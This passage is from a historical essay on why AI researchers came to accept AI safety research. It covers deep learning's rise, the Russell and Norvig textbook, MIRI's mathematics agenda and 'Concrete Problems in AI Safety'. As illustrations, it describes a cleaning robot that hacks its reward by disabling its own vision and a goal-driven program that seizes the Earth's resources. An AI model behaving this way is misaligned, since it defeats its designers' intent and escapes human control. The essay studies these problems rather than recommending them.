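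The timing and the reason Selman gave both fit. His account is credible because he had helped write the sceptical report. But he gave no figures, and his "good fraction" could mean a fifth of the field or most of it.

Selman also thought that the success of deep learning supported the "hardware hypothesis", Moravec's idea that progress in AI depended mostly on faster computers. The core ideas behind neural networks dated from the mid-1980s, but they needed several orders of magnitude more computing power and data. This is closer to Kurzweil's view than to that of the Singularity Institute, which in 2010 suspected that AI was mainly a software problem. Some researchers who disliked Kurzweil's curves may therefore have changed their minds about safety work because of the trend those curves showed.

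Progress alone was not enough to make people worry, however. The deep learning researchers knew the most about it, but they were not the first to worry. David Krueger, then a student at Montreal, recalls that Hinton, Bengio and LeCun all played down the danger when journalists asked about it. He suspects that after years as underdogs they didn't want to consider that their success might be bad news.

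Hinton and Bengio later gave their own explanations. In May 2023, after leaving Google, Hinton told the *New York Times* that he used to think AI smarter than people was "30 to 50 years or even longer away" and no longer thought so. Bengio also brought his estimates forward after the release of ChatGPT. That October, he told the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that he had been slow to accept the risks partly because it is hard on a scientist's ego to accept that decades of work might be dangerous, and that he had probably not wanted to think about it much.

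Neither explanation involves Kurzweil or the press. Both men say that progress changed their minds, but the results of 2012 were not enough, and it took the progress of 2022 and 2023. Bengio's remark also suggests that success can make researchers less willing to worry, because they have more to lose. Both men are recalling opinions from years before, and people tend to remember their own reasoning as tidier than it was. But Krueger recalls that well before ChatGPT, Bengio had already moved from something like "this is nonsense" to thinking that a few people should probably work on the problem, though it was not pressing.

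### A textbook and its author

Russell and Norvig had introduced students to the safety argument before deep learning became popular. According to MIRI's *Russell and Norvig on Friendly AI* (2013), 1,200 universities used their textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. The third edition, published in December 2009, has a section on the ethics and risks of AI. It spends a paragraph or two on each of five dangers, such as unemployment and a loss of accountability, and then discusses whether AI could end the human race.

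In their textbook, Russell and Norvig quoted Good's passage on the ultraintelligent machine and kept the condition about control that Kurzweil and Grossman had cut. They mentioned Kurzweil and Moravec but then, as MIRI noted, returned to a more worried tone. They summarised Yudkowsky's view that designers should build in friendliness from the start but recognise that their designs may be flawed and that the machine will change as it learns. *AGI and Friendly AI in the dominant AI textbook* reproduces another passage, which includes an example from Marvin Minsky. A program whose only goal is to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, might take over all the Earth's resources to build more powerful computers. Russell and Norvig concluded that even a chess program needs safeguards if it can learn and alter itself.

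There is little sign that acceptance rose after a respected textbook described the argument in 2010, which suggests that a respectable source was not enough. Early in 2011, the Singularity Institute's staff still named two investors as their most impressive supporters. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) found that mainstream computer scientists had paid the danger only limited attention before the open letter of January 2015. The textbook's discussion was easy to skip, since it took up only a few pages near the end of more than a thousand, and it described the argument without asking colleagues to act on it.

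Russell began asking other researchers to accept safety work in 2013. He chaired the panel at that year's International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, wrote the newspaper article with Hawking the next spring, and talked to researchers at conferences. In MIRI's *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014), Muehlhauser wrote that he had heard AI researchers were beginning to say that the problem looked important and to ask, "What could my students and I do about it?" He credited Russell's conversations and successful public outreach by groups at Oxford, Cambridge and MIT. His account was second-hand, and he was trying to raise $1.7 million for this kind of research at the time.

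A famous supporter can also help people who already agree. In *MIRI strategy*, a 2013 discussion on LessWrong, one commenter argued that the support of senior academics would allow junior researchers to work on MIRI's problems "without ruining their careers". Some were already working on these problems as a hobby while writing a thesis on another subject. When such people begin to work openly, acceptance seems to rise even though nobody has changed their mind.

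Russell was also reassuring, so a researcher could agree with him without feeling accused of endangering humanity. He wrote in Scientific American that machines could learn what people value by watching them and studying the huge record of human behaviour in books and films. He thought manufacturers would have strong commercial reasons to get this right, since nobody would want a household robot that cooked the cat because it did not understand the animal's sentimental value.

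But Krueger remembers that people around him in deep learning dismissed Russell as a practitioner of "good old-fashioned AI", meaning the methods that came before machine learning, so Russell's endorsement carried the least weight in the fastest-advancing part of the field. It is also unclear why Russell spoke up in 2013 and not in 2010, when his textbook already contained the argument. If recent progress in AI prompted him, his endorsement was partly a result of that progress.

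The 2015 open letter had far more prominent supporters, including Hinton, Bengio and LeCun, but it was also vaguer. GiveWell could not tell whether the signatories thought loss of control deserved research. It argued that the danger deserved attention either way, because either they did think so, and their opinion counted, or experts were signing letters about the subject without examining it. The second half of that argument is weak, because a signatory might have examined the subject, decided that loss of control didn't need research, and signed because they wanted reliable software.

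### From self-trusting proofs to cleaning robots

In April 2013, three months after changing its name, MIRI announced that it would put less effort into public outreach and concentrate on mathematics. MIRI (2013) doubted that more outreach would achieve much, and thought it could not match the prestige of Oxford and Cambridge. It also expected mathematics to win academic interest more easily than its earlier work on strategy, which was speculative and relied on assumptions that other researchers might not share. A mathematician can quickly understand a clearly stated problem and enjoy working on it without caring whether it matters to society.

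One of these problems concerns an AI that rewrites itself. Suppose the new version will also act on the basis of proofs, and the AI accepts it only if it can prove that the new version will act safely. The AI then has to trust that whatever its successor proves is true. But a theorem by the logician Martin Löb implies that a consistent formal system cannot prove, in general, that whatever it proves is true. The AI could approve a successor that reasons in a weaker system, but that successor could approve only a still weaker one, and so on. A logician can work on this puzzle without believing that anyone will build such a machine.

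The plan had some early success. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, commented on a draft of one MIRI result within hours of its posting. But the plan reached few machine learning researchers. Muehlhauser reported in MIRI's *2013 in Review* that 35 researchers attended the year's five workshops. Fifteen had doctorates, nine of them in mathematics and four in computer science, and only three of the 35 held a university post as assistant professor or above. The workshops led to less independent work than he had hoped. The top researchers MIRI wanted to work with most often complained to him that its work was not formal enough, or not clear enough to be worth the effort of understanding.

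Muehlhauser had also found that MIRI's problems could be framed "in ways palatable to academia", but that people who took them up as ordinary mathematics often drifted towards related questions that were no use for safety.

In October 2013 Holden Karnofsky brought MIRI's leaders together with two scientists who often criticised its strategy, Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt. In the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, Steinhardt doubts that mathematicians have the best skills for the job. Amodei asks why an AI should be dangerous just because it contains a vision system that nobody understands. Yudkowsky answers that he would accept many such components, but that testing could never show a superintelligence to be safe. He says a policy might succeed 10,000 times in simulation and then fail in the real world, because the real world is not another draw from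 the same distribution.

Less than three years later, the two critics helped to write the paper that did reach machine learning researchers. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, set out to study accidents, which they defined as unintended and harmful behaviour resulting from poor design. The six authors worked at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They illustrated five problems with an imaginary robot that cleans an office:

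- **Negative side effects:** it knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room.
- **Reward hacking:** its designers reward it for seeing no mess, so it turns off its own vision.
- **Scalable oversight:** it has to learn which stray objects to throw away without asking their owners every time.
- **Safe exploration:** it tries out new ways of mopping and puts a wet mop in an electrical socket.
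- **Distributional shift:** it cleans the office with harsh chemicals that worked well on a factory floor.

The first of these is a small version of Russell's argument that a system will push anything omitted from its goal to extremes. The last is much the same as Yudkowsky's objection to testing, put in machine learning terms.

Amodei and colleagues also suggested where to start. To prevent side effects, a designer could subtract a penalty from the robot's reward that grows with *d*(*s*ᵢ, *s*₀), the distance between the room's present and original states. This gives the robot a reason to leave the vase alone, but also a reason to stop people from moving their own chairs, since that changes the room too. The designer could instead compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing, so that other people's changes no longer count against it. The designer would then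 have to define "nothing", because a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box may do a lot of damage. A student could program each version in a simple simulated room and see what goes wrong. Researchers had been asking MIRI for something like this in 2014.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* deliberately kept its discussion of accidents separate from superintelligence. It noted that public discussion had concentrated on extreme scenarios, citing Bostrom's book, but argued that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios to productively discuss accidents" and that doing so could lead to imprecise speculation. Its survey of related efforts listed MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute under the heading "Futurist Community" and described MIRI's work as more philosophical than its own. In *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, the post announcing the paper on Google's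 research blog, Olah (2016) called most earlier discussion "very hypothetical and speculative". Machine learning researchers were distancing themselves from Yudkowsky, much as he had once tried to distance himself from Kurzweil.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* still owed a good deal to the futurists. Paul Christiano, a co-author, had often attended MIRI's workshops, and the Future of Life Institute's 2015 grant programme partly paid for his work on the paper. The authors thanked Karnofsky and Krueger, among many others, for comments and discussions. In an interview for the Future of Life Institute (Conn, 2016), Amodei said he had found Bostrom and Yudkowsky thought-provoking, and that the same five problems in a system more powerful than people could produce the scenarios Bostrom described. He disagreed with them mainly about tactics, because he wanted problems he could test on real systems.

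Amodei said that AI researchers had welcomed the paper even more than he expected. He was pleased that Oren Etzioni, who rejected Bostrom's warnings, had told a reporter, "These are the right people asking the right questions." That September, Etzioni published his article dismissing the threat. He praised one version of the argument and rejected another in the same year, as one would expect if the wording mattered. Amodei thought vagueness about what anyone could do had put off critics like Etzioni.

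This is good evidence that restating safety concerns in technical terms helped, but the paper also carried an endorsement from insiders, since it had Google's name on it and several of its authors were well known in deep learning. Nobody published the same list of problems under MIRI's name, so the effect of the restatement can't be separated from the effect of the endorsement. The paper's influence lasted, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) still described its classification as "commonly cited".

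Researchers also accepted something narrower than what MIRI wanted. Taylor et al. (2016), who wrote MIRI's agenda for machine learning, insisted that a solution must keep working in systems far more capable than those of the time and must not rely on the system failing to discover some fact. By that standard, a cleaning robot is not safe if it behaves well only because it has not yet found out how to switch off its camera. Researchers could welcome the work on cleaning robots without accepting this standard.

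Ariel Conn, who introduced the interview with Amodei, had watched all four of the White House's public meetings on AI that summer. She said that researcher after researcher insisted on discussing only short-term issues and then described their own work on control, transparency and bias. Krueger had a similar experience at conferences when he told people he was trying to stop AI from killing everyone. They would say "That's cool" and tell him what they worked on. They were generally no longer hostile, but he felt they were humouring a member of a cult.

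### The press and the Terminator

Acceptance of safety work grew over the same years in which stories about losing control of AI became more common in the *New York Times*. This is evidence against the claim that such stories simply put researchers off, although acceptance might have grown faster with less coverage or better coverage. It does not show that the press helped either. As machine learning succeeded, journalists had more to write about and researchers had more reason to worry, so coverage and acceptance could both have increased even if researchers had read none of the stories.

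Some testimony suggests that publicity helped, but it is cautious. Burden et al. wrote that the publicity for Bostrom's book "may have contributed" to the growth of research and funding that followed, and they also credited deep learning. In 2014 Muehlhauser praised the outreach of other groups and attributed its success partly to their universities and impressive advisory boards. He was less enthusiastic about the early outreach of his own organisation, MIRI. In *MIRI strategy*, he wrote that Yudkowsky's early appeals to the public had attracted people for their "interest in future technology", and that apart from a few good ones, their responses to his arguments were more or less random. He was defending MIRI's decision not to print a pamphlet, but he had no obvious reason to disparage its earlier efforts.

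Selman, Amodei, Hinton and Bengio did not say that an article had changed their minds. That is only weak evidence that the press had no effect, because few scientists would want to credit a magazine and some would not have noticed its influence.

In *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, made the most direct claim that the media did harm. He thought sensational coverage had probably given many AI researchers "Terminator-aversion", meaning that they connect any mention of danger from AI with unscientific ideas from Hollywood films, perhaps without realising it.

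The idea is plausible. Amodei was relieved that reporters had covered his paper without writing that "Terminator robots are going to kill us all", so he evidently thought such stories were a problem. But Yampolskiy offered no survey, interviews or experiment to support the idea. A simple test would be to give researchers the same safety argument with and without a picture of a Terminator and compare their opinions. The first *Terminator* film came out in 1984, and journalists were still using its imagery in 2016, so an aversion to that imagery could explain why few researchers accepted safety work at first, but not why more did later. The hypothesis also covers only killer robots, whereas Kurzweil promised immortality, and a researcher might find one ridiculous and not the other.

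Yampolskiy reported an incident that points to a different motive. After a paper appeared on how someone might deliberately build a malevolent AI, senior researchers contacted its authors, worried about the effect on research funding. People who remembered the AI winters could have had that worry regardless of the film. Yampolskiy thought the remedy was education, since "a sharp mind" would struggle to study the best writing on the subject and remain unconvinced. Yet he quoted Dubhashi and Lappin, who knew Bostrom's argument well and were not convinced.

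### The order of events

Progress in neural networks most likely started the change. The standard textbook, by two famous researchers, included the argument for safety work by the end of 2009, but little happened until neural networks began to work. Restating the argument can't have started the change, because Selman described the shift in opinion 17 months before *Concrete Problems* appeared.

But progress did not necessarily make researchers worry about the danger. Hinton and Bengio remained largely unworried for another decade. The other causes seem to have mattered more in changing researchers' views. Russell made it easier for them to raise the subject with colleagues, and Amodei's group gave them work they could do on it. Expectations about when human-level AI would arrive do not fully explain the change either. In Grace's surveys, support for safety research rose sharply between 2016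 and 2022, while the expected date hardly moved.

The technical papers also depended on progress in machine learning. Amodei and colleagues pointed out that side effects are much more likely in complex environments, and that a system may need to be quite sophisticated before it can dangerously exploit flaws in its reward. They thought this might explain why so few people had studied these problems before. The same paper would have been difficult to write in 2005 for researchers whose programs did simpler tasks, such as filtering spam.

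The celebrity coverage of 2014 mostly came too late to have started the change. Muehlhauser wrote that AI researchers were asking for a technical agenda in mid-2014, after Hawking's article with Russell but before Musk compared AI to nuclear weapons in August and Hawking spoke to the BBC in December. The later coverage may have sped up a change already under way, or researchers may have accepted safety work in spite of it.
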